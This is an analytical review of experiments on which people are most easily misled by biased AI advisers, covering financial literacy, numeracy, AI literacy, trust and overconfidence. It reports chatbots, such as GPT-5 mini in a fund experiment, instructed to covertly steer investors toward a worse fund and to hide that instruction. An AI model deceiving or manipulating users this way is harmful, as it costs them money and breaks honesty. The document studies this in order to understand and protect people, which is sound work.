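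The analysis also includes no interaction term between traits and chatbots, so it cannot show that manipulation affected people with low self-esteem more than others. The study did not measure numeracy, financial literacy or knowledge of AI, and it admitted only people who had already used AI assistants. To protect people from distress, it excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness, so it may have left out some of the people most at risk.

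Akbulut and colleagues asked about several of the missing traits. After the conversation, participants rated themselves on six statements from the AI literacy scale by Wang, Rau and Yuan. These covered whether they could identify the AI in products they use, whether they could use AI skilfully at work, and whether they found new AI tools hard to learn. The last is close to a measure of self-efficacy. Another five statements covered their attitude to AI, such as whether it would improve their life. People in the finance studies also answered the Big Three financial literacy questions and six questions about their willingness to take financial risks.

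The paper does not break down any result by these answers, but the finance studies included about 1,440 people who initially leaned against the promoted fund. If about half of them were financially literate, this sample could be used to reliably detect a difference of roughly 15 percentage points in how much the chatbot moved the two halves. The researchers intend to release their data, so others may be able to check. The AI literacy answers would be less useful than the financial ones because they are self-ratings collected after the chat, and none of the statements concerns hidden instructions or whether people can tell when an AI is trying to influence them.

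The book experiment collected its background information at a better time, before people started shopping. Of the participants, 36.5% used an AI assistant every day and only 4.5% never did. The researchers also measured how positive people felt about AI. They found no significant differences between the effects of the five language models, but they did not compare the effects on different kinds of reader. They name AI literacy as a subject for future work. With about 400 people in each group, their data would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 18 points in the chatbot's effect between frequent and infrequent AI users, if the two were equally common.

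## Do financial literacy and numeracy protect people from a biased AI adviser?

People who know more about finance make somewhat better choices after talking to a biased chatbot, but it is unclear whether the chatbot influences them less. The best evidence comes from the fund experiment that Greubel and colleagues ran in April and May 2026 with 3,700 participants, of whom 2,300 played investors and the rest played human advisers or stood in for a bank.

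### Two funds and one right answer

Investors received 100 currency units in each of six rounds. They set a fixed contribution of 15 to 100 units per round to a share index fund, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each round the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30%, and otherwise fell by 10%. Investors saw the exact fees only after setting their contribution. One fund charged 2 units per contribution plus 9% of the final value (the 9% fund below), and the other charged 6 units plus 3% (the 3% fund).

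Both funds tracked the same index, so growth multiplied the money in each by the same amount and could not change which was better. For a contribution of x, an investor only had to compare 0.91 × (x − 2) in the 9% fund with 0.97 × (x − 6) in the 3% fund. The two are equal when

0.91x − 1.82 = 0.97x − 5.82

which gives 0.06x = 4, or x = 66.7. Below that contribution the 9% fund is always better, and above it the 3% fund is. A contribution of 45, for example, is worth 39.1 units after fees in the 9% fund and 37.8 in the 3% fund. A contribution of 100 is worth 89.2 in the 9% fund and 91.2 in the 3% fund.

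An investor can also compare the funds by turning each flat fee into a percentage of the contribution and adding it to the fund's percentage fee. For a contribution of 45 units, the 9% fund costs 4.4% + 9% = 13.4% and the 3% fund costs 13.3% + 3% = 16.3%. At 100 units, the totals are 11% and 9%. The researchers set the fees so that this shortcut always finds the better fund. An investor who understood the two fees therefore needed only one division and one addition per fund, so the task mostly tests basic numeracy.

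However, mistakes cost investors little. With average growth, choosing the wrong fund cost an investor about 6p at a contribution of 100 and less than 4p at 45, while participants earned £4.46 on average. Investors who could have done the calculation may not have bothered, and they might take more care with a real pension.

### How far the chatbot moved investors

Three hundred investors chose a fund without advice, and 63.7% of them picked the better one. The others first consulted a neutral chatbot, a chatbot that their bank supposedly provided, an ordinary participant acting as an adviser, or someone who reported working as a financial adviser. Each adviser promoted a randomly drawn fund, so some investors got good advice and others got bad.

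The chatbots ran on GPT-5 mini and were given the investor's contribution and both sets of fees. They were instructed to answer in no more than three short sentences, to steer undecided investors subtly towards the assigned fund, and never to reveal that they had been assigned one. Investors most commonly sent only one message.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
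|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by about 24 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29 points when it promoted the worse one.

Telling investors about the bank's interest made no measurable difference. When the chatbots promoted the worse fund, investors chose correctly only 0.8 percentage points more often with the bank's chatbot than with the neutral one, although the data are compatible with a benefit of up to about 9 points. The disclosure was also vague, telling investors that another participant, representing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice, but not how large it was or which fund would trigger it.

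When promoting the worse fund, ordinary participants did about half as much damage as the chatbots. Professionals came much closer to the chatbots, and the 3.6-point gap could easily be due to chance, since only 200 investors talked to a professional.

The chatbots may have had better arguments. The researchers asked GPT-5 mini to rate the persuasiveness of each conversation from 1 to 9 without telling it whether the adviser was human. Chatbots averaged 6.2 and humans 4.7. Adjusting for these ratings cut the gap in success between chatbots and humans from 12.2 points to 2.2. Ratings from a different company's model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results, which helps address the concern that a model might favour its own style of writing.

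### Investors who chose well on their own

The researchers used how much people contributed as a rough sign of how well they understood the task. The index grew by 18% a round on average, so contributing a lot made sense for anyone who could tolerate some risk. Those who contributed 67 units or more did score higher on financial literacy, but were also more willing to take risks. The main groups included 1,203 of these larger investors and 897 smaller ones.

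| Share who chose the better fund | Larger investors | Smaller investors |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 87.7% | 28.1% |
| Neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund | 48.4% | 15.8% |
| Bank's chatbot promoted the worse fund | 47.9% | 18.9% |
| Neutral chatbot promoted the better fund | 95.0% | 74.4% |
| Bank's chatbot promoted the better fund | 93.3% | 85.6% |

*How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), a University of Bayreuth press release about the study, reports the researchers' conclusion that AI can persuade financially capable people to abandon choices they would have got right. The figures support this, since the larger investors did about 39 points worse after bad advice from a chatbot. The smaller investors did only 9 to 12 points worse, but the table does not show that capable people are easier to mislead.

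Part of the difference is a floor effect. Smaller investors started at 28.1%, so they could not have lost 39 points.

The starting figure of 28.1% is strangely low, because people who picked at random would have been right half the time. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many investors chose the fund with the lower percentage fee, which the experiment called a management fee, because it resembles the total expense ratio that real funds quote. This rule always picks the 3% fund, which is the right choice only for people who contribute 67 units or more. People who invested more could therefore look much more skilled without doing any extra arithmetic.

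The pattern is easier to see if the same results show how many people chose the 3% fund, whether or not it was right for them:

| Share who chose the 3% fund | Larger investors | Smaller investors |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 87.7% | 71.9% |
| Neutral chatbot promoted the 9% fund | 48.4% | 25.6% |
| Neutral chatbot promoted the 3% fund | 95.0% | 84.2% |

Without advice, most people in both groups chose the 3% fund. The groups differed by 60 points in accuracy but by only 16 points in what they picked.

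When the neutral chatbot promoted the 9% fund, the share choosing the 3% fund fell by 39 percentage points among larger investors and 46 among smaller ones. The odds of choosing the 3% fund fell by almost the same factor in both groups, 7.6 for larger investors and 7.4 for smaller ones. The chatbot was about equally effective at persuading both groups not to choose the fund that most of them would have picked, which harmed larger investors and helped smaller ones.

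The bank's chatbot moved smaller investors even further, by 57 points compared with 40 for larger ones. Larger investors may have been harder to persuade, but the chatbot also had a stronger case for recommending the 9% fund to smaller investors. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how the groups would respond to equally misleading advice.

On these figures, smaller investors would do better with the neutral chatbot than alone if it promoted the right fund at least 21% of the time, while larger investors would need it to be right at least 84% of the time. These thresholds depend heavily on the fees in this experiment, but they show why telling everyone to ignore AI advice could hurt the people who choose worst without it.

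### What the financial literacy score adds

Contribution size is a poor stand-in for knowledge, so the financial literacy test is more informative. It had the Big Three questions and one about a share that falls by 40% and then rises by 40%. (The investor has lost money, because £1,000 falls to £600 and then rises only to £840.) Scores ran from 0 to 4 and averaged 3.49. At least half of the investors got full marks, so this test also had a ceiling effect.

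Among investors whose chatbot promoted the worse fund, each extra correct answer was associated with a 4.9 percentage point higher chance of choosing the better fund (standard error 2.5), after adjusting for contribution size, education, occupation and other characteristics. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, each extra correct answer was associated with a 1.4 point lower chance of choosing it, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

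This is consistent with financial literacy protecting people from bad advice, though the protection would be modest. Two extra correct answers would be associated with a rate of correct choices about 10 points higher, which is roughly a third of the drop caused by the biased chatbot. The 95% confidence interval for each extra answer runs from almost zero to about 10 points.

Another possibility is that literacy gives no protection, and literate investors are just better at choosing funds, with or without a chatbot. This advantage would be hard to see among investors who received good advice, because nearly nine in ten of them chose correctly, leaving few for literacy to help. The paper reports no test of the interaction between literacy and bad advice, which could distinguish skill at choosing funds from resistance to bad advice. With only 300 unadvised investors, such a test would probably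 be reliable only if the difference were around 12 points per question, more than twice the whole estimate of 4.9.

The 4.9-point estimate may leave out part of literacy's effect because it adjusts for contribution size. Each extra correct answer also went with a 6.5-point higher chance of contributing at least 67 units, and under bad chatbot advice, investors who contributed that much were 30.6 points more likely to choose correctly. Multiplying the two gives about 2 points per answer that the adjustment removes, so without it the estimate would be nearer 7. Those 2 points reflect literacy if literate people contribute more because they understand the task, but luck if they merely benefit from a rule that happens to suit large contributions.

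The researchers dropped anyone who got a comprehension question wrong twice, which may have removed some of the least literate people. This probably mattered more than asking the literacy questions after the investment task.

A second estimate is similar, but it is only partly independent of the first because many of the same investors are in both. Among investors who received bad advice from either the bank's chatbot or an ordinary participant, each additional correct answer was associated with a rate of correct choices 5.5 points higher (standard error 2.3).

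### Mathematical skill

Greubel and colleagues measured mathematical skill only by asking investors to rate their own, on five levels from very low to very high. When the chatbot gave bad advice, none of the higher levels differed significantly from "very low". This comparison is uninformative because only 23 of the 2,300 investors rated themselves that low.

Comparing the "very high" group with the "moderate" group is more suggestive. Under bad chatbot advice, the share of correct choices was about 16 points higher among people who rated their skill as very high, with a standard error of roughly 7 or 8. But there were only about 50 of them, and this is one of many comparisons someone could pick from the results. As with literacy, they may also have chosen better without advice. The data therefore don't clearly show that mathematical skill protects people, but they don't rule it out.

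The chatbot was instructed to avoid calculations unless someone asked for a simple one, and to reply that it was impossible to work out all the possible payouts. Investors who wanted to compare the funds properly therefore had to do much of the arithmetic themselves.

Some investors seem to have noticed when the recommendation was badly wrong. Under bad chatbot advice, the share of correct choices was 0.6 points higher for each unit between an investor's contribution and the switching point of 66.7, or 18 points higher over 30 units. Larger errors are easier to see without a full calculation. For someone contributing 15 units, for example, the 3% fund's flat fee takes 6 of them, or 40%, before the money is invested. Basic numeracy may therefore protect people from badly wrong advice but help less when the recommended fund is only slightly worse.

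A study would provide better evidence if it tested people's numeracy before randomly assigning them to receive biased advice, honest advice or no advice. None of the main experiments described so far did this.

Such a study might not find that numeracy helps. Choi and colleagues cite 2019 research by Logg, Minson and Moore on "algorithm appreciation", people's tendency to prefer algorithmic to human judgement. If people who are comfortable with numbers have more respect for a calculation, they could be more willing to accept a computer's recommendation and less inclined to check it for mistakes, even though they would be better at finding them.

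### Financial knowledge and ordinary AI advice

The pension experiment by Choi and colleagues shows how knowledge relates to following AI advice that was not designed to mislead. In the experiment, 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension among 11 products. Each then saw one of two AI-recommended portfolios, one riskier than the other, and could change their allocation.

On average, final portfolios reflected 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. Most people (81%) revised their portfolio, and those who did moved about halfway towards the recommendation.

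Participants later answered five questions on financial literacy and six on cognitive reflection. People who got all 11 right moved 0.041 closer to the AI's portfolio than others did (standard error 0.032), on a scale where the average participant moved 0.11 closer. This difference could easily be due to chance. The result is compatible with top scorers following the advice almost twice as closely as others, or slightly less closely.

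This comparison also discards much of the information in the quiz scores. The average score was between 6 and 7, so a person with 10 correct answers counted the same as someone with none. An analysis of the full range of scores could find a relationship that this one missed.

In 59% of cases, participants' first portfolio offered less return for its risk than the recommended one, so they had more to gain from the advice. These participants made larger changes than the others but did not end up significantly closer to the recommendation.

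Neither portfolio was plainly better, so moving towards one was not a mistake. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether knowledgeable people can spot bad advice, but it gives some reason to doubt that they generally ignore AI advice.

### Different questions lead to different advice

Financial literacy could also affect what an AI recommends, because people at home have to decide what to ask and which details to include. In the fund experiment, every investor faced the same choice and the chatbot already had information about their contribution.

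In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing and to describe their finances. They kept 952 responses and simulated what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22. Each year, the simulation drew a request from a respondent similar to the simulated person in age, income and employment status, and replaced the figures in it with the simulated person's. A second model turned the advice into amounts to spend, save and invest.

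To study financial literacy, the researchers ran the simulation once with requests from people who had answered all the Big Five questions correctly and once with requests from everyone else. Incomes, job losses and market returns followed the same random pattern in both runs. Average wealth at 60 was $46,000 (4.1%) lower with the less literate group's requests.

Most of the gap came from investing. GPT-5.2 recommended that the less literate group keep 1.64 percentage points less of its wealth in shares. It also told this group to save slightly more, which partly made up for the lower returns.

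The words used by more and less literate people suggest that the groups asked about different things. The study does not establish that less literate people get worse advice because they ask vaguer questions. Holding fewer shares isn't necessarily worse, because it lowers expected wealth but also reduces risk, which some people may prefer. When requests mentioned attitudes to risk, GPT-5.2 recommended moving about 2 points less into shares. Some of the wealth gap could therefore come from advice that matched what people said they wanted.

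The average gap between the literacy groups is also small compared with the randomness in AI advice. When the researchers submitted the same request five times, the recommended share of wealth in equities typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. This randomness would affect a single request more than the literacy gap would, but over a working life it tends to cancel out, while a consistent gap adds up.

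There is better evidence that the form of a request matters. The researchers also wrote a structured request that gave full financial details and asked the model to act as a professional adviser. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half. With ordinary requests, GPT-5.2's advice implied cutting spending by a similar proportion, even though people had savings. With the structured request, the cut was smaller and spending recovered faster. Choukhmane told MIT Sloan that regular people don't write their prompts the way a finance professor does.

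Models can also change their advice based on who people say they are. Choukhmane and colleagues separately tested this by randomly adding "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to requests that did not reveal the writer's gender. The label alone accounted for about a third of the resulting gender gap in recommended holdings of diversified share funds, and differences in what men and women wrote accounted for the rest. The researchers did not run an equivalent test for financial literacy. Adding "I am a beginner" to identical requests would show whether that label alone changes a model's advice.

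GPT-5.2 had no instructions to favour a product, so none of this involves manipulation. But the finding means less literate savers could end up worse off with AI even if they were no easier to mislead. A standard experiment on susceptibility would miss that disadvantage because it gives everyone the same decision and largely controls what the chatbot knows.

### Explanations matched to what people know

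Financially literate people may also need a different kind of persuasion. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) studied chatbots that tried to correct financial misconceptions. In the first experiment, belief in people's most strongly held misconception fell about 30 points more than belief in a neutral statement, on a scale from −100 to 100. The correction was still detectable 10 days later.

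People with below-average financial sophistication changed their beliefs by about 23 points more than others, after adjusting for how strongly they held those beliefs beforehand. They also found the chatbot more credible, which explained part of the difference. The larger change does not by itself show that they are easier to manipulate, because people who know less have more to learn from a correct explanation. It could still be a warning sign, since someone who readily believes an honest chatbot might also believe a dishonest one.

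In a second experiment, the chatbot's effect depended heavily on its instructions. A chatbot told to correct a misconception reduced belief in it by about 49 points compared with an unrelated task. A chatbot told only to discuss the misconception had no detectable effect on average, but it left 27.6% of people more convinced of the misconception, compared with 10.8% of those who did the unrelated task. An AI can therefore reinforce financial misconceptions even when it isn't instructed to mislead.

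The third experiment varied the complexity of the explanations. Some people received explanations that matched their self-rated financial sophistication, and others received explanations at least three levels above or below it. Matched explanations reduced belief in misconceptions by 54 points. Explanations that were too simple reduced it by about 29 points less, and people found them less convincing and the chatbot less competent. Explanations that were too complex worked about as well as matched ones.

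Some of the 29-point gap may reflect who received the simple explanations. Only people who rate themselves fairly highly can receive an explanation three levels below their own, and more sophisticated people were harder to persuade in the first experiment.

Even so, the result suggests another reason why literate investors had a modest advantage in the fund experiment. Greubel and colleagues instructed their chatbot to avoid technical language and explain things simply enough for someone without a financial background. Literate investors may have resisted partly because the advice sounded too basic. Ross and colleagues tested only attempts to correct false beliefs. But if matching also makes misleading advice more convincing, a chatbot that adapted to each investor could remove some of that advantage.

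## Do people who know more about AI resist it better?

People who score higher on tests of AI knowledge are less keen to hand many kinds of task over to AI. There is much less evidence on whether they are also harder to mislead when they talk to a chatbot.

### Who wants to use AI

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), 64% of 301 online participants predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more, and 17% predicted they would want to use it less. All 36 executives the researchers surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at the more knowledgeable customers.

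In their own studies, the researchers mostly found the opposite. They used two tests of AI literacy. One has 25 questions on where companies use AI and algorithms, how these work, how to use them well and how the law regulates them. To make the other, the researchers had Claude and ChatGPT write questions for each of 17 AI competencies from a published list, then picked the best question for each. The table shows how people's interest in AI, measured on five- or seven-point scales, changed with each extra correct answer.

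| Participants | Outcome | Questions in test | Change per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments | 25 | −0.05 |
| 401 Mechanical Turk workers | Use of AI tools in the past six months | 17 | −0.09 |
| 1,006 US adults, representative sample | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | 25 | −0.10 |
| 1,000 people on Prolific | General openness to AI products | 17 | −0.04 |
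| 1,099 Mechanical Turk workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks | 25 | −0.05 |
| 1,006 people, split into two groups | Preference for AI on tasks that seem to need human qualities | 17 | −0.12 |
| | Preference for AI on tasks that do not | 17 | +0.08 |

These links are modest. In the representative US sample, people who answered ten more questions correctly placed their preference, on average, about one point closer to the human end of a seven-point scale. Expressed as correlations, the first five results range from about −0.07 to −0.32.

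The seventh study compared 27 countries. In countries that scored twice as high on an index of AI talent, about 6 percentage points fewer people agreed with statements about AI, for example that AI products make their life easier. Adjusting for national development cut the difference to about 4 points. This study is the weakest of the seven because its index counts things like AI job titles and programming activity, which are poor measures of what ordinary citizens know.

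Tully and colleagues think that people who know little about AI find it magical. Rating jokes seems to take a sense of humour, for example, and someone who doesn't know that a program does it by pattern matching may feel awe that a machine can have one. In the representative sample, lower scorers agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". But those beliefs accounted for only about 10% to 30% of the link between knowledge and preference, so most of the link must come from something else. The researchers submitted their paper in May 2024, and chatbots have become far more ordinary since then, so awe may now matter less.

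The last two rows of the table fit the magic theory better. On tasks that people associate with logic or computation, where AI seems less magical, the link reversed and people with higher scores were keener on AI.

Careless answering might explain some of this, though. People who click at random get low test scores, and their stated preferences average out near the middle of the scale. This makes low scorers look unusually keen on AI where most people prefer a human, and unusually reluctant where most people prefer AI, so careless answering could produce both the main result and its reversal. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because in the study of 26 tasks the link remained after the researchers excluded people who failed a late attention check or admitted answering at random.

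### Wanting to use AI and following its bad advice

No one in these seven studies received advice from an AI and decided whether to take it. The undergraduate study came closest. Its scale ran from not using the chatbot, to using it for ideas or a first draft, to fact-checking its text, to handing the text in unread. A student near the top of that scale would presumably be easy to mislead. But the odds of using the chatbot at all also fell by about 12% for each extra correct answer, so the result doesn't only reflect how carefully students check.

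Willingness to use AI still affects how often people come to harm. Suppose less literate savers consult a biased chatbot for 60% of their purchases and more literate savers for 30%, and the chatbot leads both groups to a bad purchase in 30% of those cases. Less literate savers would then make twice as many bad purchases because of the chatbot (18% of purchases against 9%), although both groups are equally susceptible when they consult it. Knowledge would protect the more literate savers only by making them consult it less often.

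### Why literate investors listened more to AI forecasts

Investors with more AI literacy respond more to AI in at least one setting. In *Man vs. Machine*, Stradi and Verdickt (2024) gave US participants forecasts of the return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and recorded how far they revised their own expectations. The experiments involved 3,600 people, who were paid according to their answers. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,800 participants to forecasts from human analysts, AI systems or a combination of the two (University of Auckland, *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?*, 2024).

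People generally moved towards the forecasts, but less when AI was involved, apparently because they found those forecasts less credible. Investors with high AI literacy responded more to the AI forecasts than other investors did, as did women and Democrats. Describing a more complex model made people respond less.

This result and what Tully and colleagues found can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Forecasting an index takes data and calculation, and people with higher test scores preferred AI for that kind of task. In the Prolific study, people with higher scores also rated AI as more capable and feared it less, though they were slightly less open to AI products. Someone who thinks a system is good with numbers has a reason to take its forecast seriously, whether or not they would use it for other tasks, such as writing a poem.

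The studies also measured different outcomes. Stradi and Verdickt showed everyone a forecast, while Tully and colleagues asked people whether they would use AI at all. A person could rarely consult AI and still give its answers full weight. And since most investors discounted AI forecasts, the literate ones may only have been treating AI more like a human analyst, which doesn't show that they were gullible.

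Results could also depend on how researchers measure AI literacy, since a study that used self-ratings could easily contradict one that used a test without either being wrong.

The forecast experiments cannot show whether AI-literate investors would follow a biased forecast. Their knowledge would make them more susceptible if they moved further towards honest and biased forecasts alike, but it would protect them if they moved further only towards the honest ones.

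### A quiz with misleading hints

*Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek, 2024) used a quiz modelled on *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* in an early attempt to find out which people AI misleads. Players had to answer 12 general-knowledge questions in a row, each with four options. They could ask for a hint, which the researchers had generated in advance with Llama 2. The hint was an argument for the right answer 62.5% of the time and for a wrong one otherwise. Players knew that some hints were misleading but not how many. If they answered without a hint, they had a 50% chance of being asked whether they were sure and shown a hint for a different answer.

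The researchers ran the game at two events in Poland. People played 266 games at a mathematics day attended mainly by secondary school pupils, and 48 at a machine learning conference, whose attendees probably knew a great deal about AI.

Players saw 1,373 misleading hints and chose the suggested answer 459 times, or 33%. That figure overstates the hints' influence, because some players would have picked the same wrong answer anyway. Someone guessing blindly among four options would match the hint 25% of the time. Players who had already chosen the correct answer before seeing a misleading hint switched to the wrong one about 17% of the time, which is a better measure of influence. Even this figure lacks a comparison with players who were asked whether they were sure but saw no hint.

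Age, gender, education and the event people attended did not predict who followed misleading hints. The estimated difference between the two audiences was about 6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The conference supplied only 48 games, which may be too few to detect a real benefit of expertise. Attending a conference is also only a rough sign of knowledge, and the two audiences presumably differed in other ways, such as how many quiz answers they knew.

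Players' earlier experience with the hints did seem to matter. The larger the share of truthful hints they had seen, the more they followed later hints and the less often they rejected misleading ones (P = 0.003). Wilczyński and colleagues read this as a sign that good experiences with AI make people less watchful.

Some or all of the apparent effect of experience could come from differences in general knowledge. The game's hints always supported a different answer from the player's own, so a player who answered correctly without help could only be shown a misleading hint. Players with good general knowledge would therefore see fewer truthful hints, and they would also be better at rejecting misleading ones because they knew the answers. Randomly assigning players to start with a run of truthful or misleading hints would separate the effect of experience from that of general knowledge.

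Later experiments, such as those by Sabour et al. and Akbulut et al., used whole conversations instead of single hints and added comparison groups. But they do not show whether people who know more about AI are misled less.

### Trust in AI and dislike of it

Trust in AI is distinct from knowledge of it, because people can know a lot about AI and trust it, or know little and distrust it. Trust could plausibly predict who follows an AI adviser. In the forecast experiments, lower credibility went with smaller revisions, and Sabour and colleagues found a weak, non-significant link in the same direction.

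Disliking AI advice does less to stop people from following it than one might expect. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) reports two experiments, with 138 and 578 people, in which participants played an investment game for real rewards. In each round they chose how much to invest, received advice from either an AI or a human, and made a final choice. The first experiment had 32 rounds and the second had 26. Participants also rated which kind of adviser they preferred on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), with 50 meaning indifferent.

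In the first experiment, the average preference was 56.8, slightly in favour of humans. Yet people used advice from both sources about equally, moving on average 43% of the way towards it, which is within the usual range for advice of any kind. The second experiment gave the same results. People's stated intention to take the advice predicted what they did better than their preference did.

People who strongly preferred human advisers still made more use of human advice, and people who strongly preferred AI made more use of AI advice. A later summary by Musso, covering all 716 participants, suggests that preference and use of advice are independent. That seems overstated if people with strong preferences acted on them.

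The average of 56.8 also means that the typical participant was close to indifferent. The experiments show that a mild preference for humans does not stop people from using AI advice, but not that people who dislike AI are just as easily influenced by it. Preferences are also relative, so someone who rates a human adviser nine out of ten and an AI eight prefers the human but can reasonably listen to either. Outside the laboratory, people who dislike AI can choose not to ask it anything, which these participants could not do.

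The investment game also did not test manipulation, and people who distrust all AI advice benefit less from good advice as well as being harmed less by bad advice. Suppose an investor in the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues gave the neutral chatbot's advice half as much weight as others did. Good advice might then raise their chance of choosing correctly by 12 percentage points instead of 24, and bad advice might lower it by 15 instead of 29. On these figures, distrusting all the chatbot's advice improves people's choices only if it promotes the wrong fund more than about 45% of the time.

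Distrust protects people better if they can direct it at the advice that deserves it. The students studied by Jones and colleagues failed to do this when they got no feedback.

### Why knowing about AI might not protect people

Part of the answer may be that many studies measure confidence instead of knowledge. Self-ratings of AI literacy correlate with test scores at only about 0.055. Even if tested literacy correlated with resistance to manipulation at 0.30, self-rated literacy would correlate with resistance at less than 0.02, assuming confidence itself had no effect. A study would need around 29,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small. So it is unsurprising that self-rated AI literacy did not predict persuasion in a recent training experiment, and that result is almost no evidence about the effect of real knowledge. This explanation cannot account for the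 results of Tully and colleagues, who used tests instead of self-ratings.

Another possibility is that people learn to trust AI by using it. Most chatbots answer most questions honestly, so regular users have received plenty of good advice before they get a biased recommendation. The quiz is weak evidence for this, for the reasons above, but research on learning from experience makes it plausible. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies with 1,351 people. It first asked experienced participants to advise others, and they leaned towards the option that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. If people judge advisers in the same way, they could come to trust a chatbot because it helps with recipes and emails, and then follow its bad advice about a pension.

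Users also need feedback to learn when not to trust a chatbot. They soon find out whether a recipe worked, but may never discover that a fund was overpriced, so bad financial advice does little to reduce their trust. If this account is right, frequent users are most at risk, and they are not necessarily the most knowledgeable. Among the 401 Mechanical Turk workers, those who used AI tools more often scored lower on the test. The account could explain why familiarity fails to protect people, but not why someone with a high test score and little experience would be easy to mislead.

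Understanding how a model works does not reveal what a company has instructed it to do, and this is the explanation that best fits manipulation by a company. GPT-5 mini nearly always found the better fund when Greubel and colleagues asked it neutrally, but the same model persuaded investors to choose the worse fund when its instructions changed. An engineer who could describe the model's training in detail could not tell from that knowledge alone which instructions it was following. Knowledge of AI should help more against mistakes caused by how models work, such as invented sources. Experiments could test this by giving the same people both kinds of bad advice.

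Not knowing a chatbot's instructions can't be the only reason people follow its manipulative advice, however. Investors who knew that a chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice did no better than others, and a warning that a chatbot would promote certain books had little effect on which books people chose. People who know that an adviser may be biased still have to work out whether a particular recommendation is wrong, and for that they need to understand funds or books.

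Some accurate beliefs about AI might even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against whatever the person had first said, but some people believed they were talking to another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

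This seems to happen because people see little point in arguing with a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said that it could not hold an opinion or that its position was hard-coded. These descriptions are close to the truth for a chatbot instructed to promote a product. Because the researchers randomly assigned what people believed about their partner, the difference in persuasion can be attributed to that belief. It is less certain that people changed their minds because they argued less, since the researchers did not randomly assign how much people argued.

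If Tomaino is right about that step, the same knowledge could make people more likely to resist or less. A saver who learns that a company can fix a chatbot's goals in advance might discount its recommendation, or might decide that objecting is useless and never ask the question about fees that would have shown which fund was worse.

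## Do overconfidence, age, education or income mark out who is vulnerable?

The evidence that age, income or confidence identifies who is easy to mislead is weak or mixed, and little of it comes from people talking to a manipulative AI. These traits are easier to find out than numeracy and AI literacy, which require a test. A bank or regulator can readily see age and income, and can find out how confident someone is with one question.

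### How researchers score overconfidence

Overconfidence here means the gap between how much people think they know and how much they know when tested. Because ratings and test scores use different scales, researchers usually first convert each to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average:

overconfidence = z(self-rating) − z(test score)

*AI for Financial Advice, Fraud Loss, and the Moderating Effect* (2026) applied this formula to a large US survey. Respondents rated their financial knowledge from 1 to 7, averaging 4.89 (standard deviation 1.39). They also answered seven questions, averaging 3.03 correct (standard deviation 1.71).

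On those figures, two very different people can get nearly the same score:

- Someone who rates their knowledge at 7 and gets five answers right scores 1.52 − 1.15 = 0.37.
- Someone who rates their knowledge at 3 and gets nothing right scores −1.36 − (−1.77) = 0.41.

The first person knows more than most people, while the second knows very little and partly admits it. If one of them were easier to mislead, the overconfidence score would not show it.

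The average person scores zero by definition, so a score of zero doesn't mean that someone judges their knowledge accurately, either. Here, the average person got fewer than half the questions right. If everyone in the country overrated themselves by the same amount, nobody's score would change.

The score also partly measures low knowledge. Someone who gets all seven questions right cannot count as overconfident, because even the top self-rating gives a score of 1.52 − 2.32 = −0.80. But any self-rating of 3 or more counts as overconfident for someone who gets none right.

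Finally, subtracting one noisy measure from another produces an even noisier one. If both measures have a reliability of 0.70 and correlate at 0.40, the reliability of the difference is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50. It is usually better to enter the self-rating and the test score as separate terms in a regression, which shows whether confidence matters among people with the same test score.

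### Interest in AI advice and losses to fraud

The fraud study used the 2024 National Financial Capability Study, which surveyed 25,539 US adults. Respondents who believed they had been targeted by financial fraud in the past year were asked whether they had lost money. Of the 3,689 who gave a usable answer, 1,644 (45%) had lost money. The researchers analysed just under 3,000 people after dropping those with missing answers.

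Respondents also said whether they would be interested in financial advice from AI. Those who said yes had about 40% lower odds of having lost money, after adjusting for income, employment, marital status, gender and willingness to take risks. For example, if 45% of uninterested people had lost money, about 33% of similar interested people would have. The paper's conclusion at one point describes the association between interest and losses as positive, but its results show that it is negative.

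Overconfidence weakened this link. For each extra point on the overconfidence score, the odds ratio comparing interested with uninterested people was multiplied by 1.16 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.32). The researchers conclude that overconfident people who are open to AI advice may be a high-risk group. But the odds ratio is 0.60 at a score of zero, and the highest possible score is about 3.3, for someone who rates their knowledge at 7 and gets nothing right. At that score, the model gives an odds ratio of 0.60 × 1.16³·³ = 0.98, so the most overconfident people who were interested in AI were at no more risk than equally overconfident people who were not.

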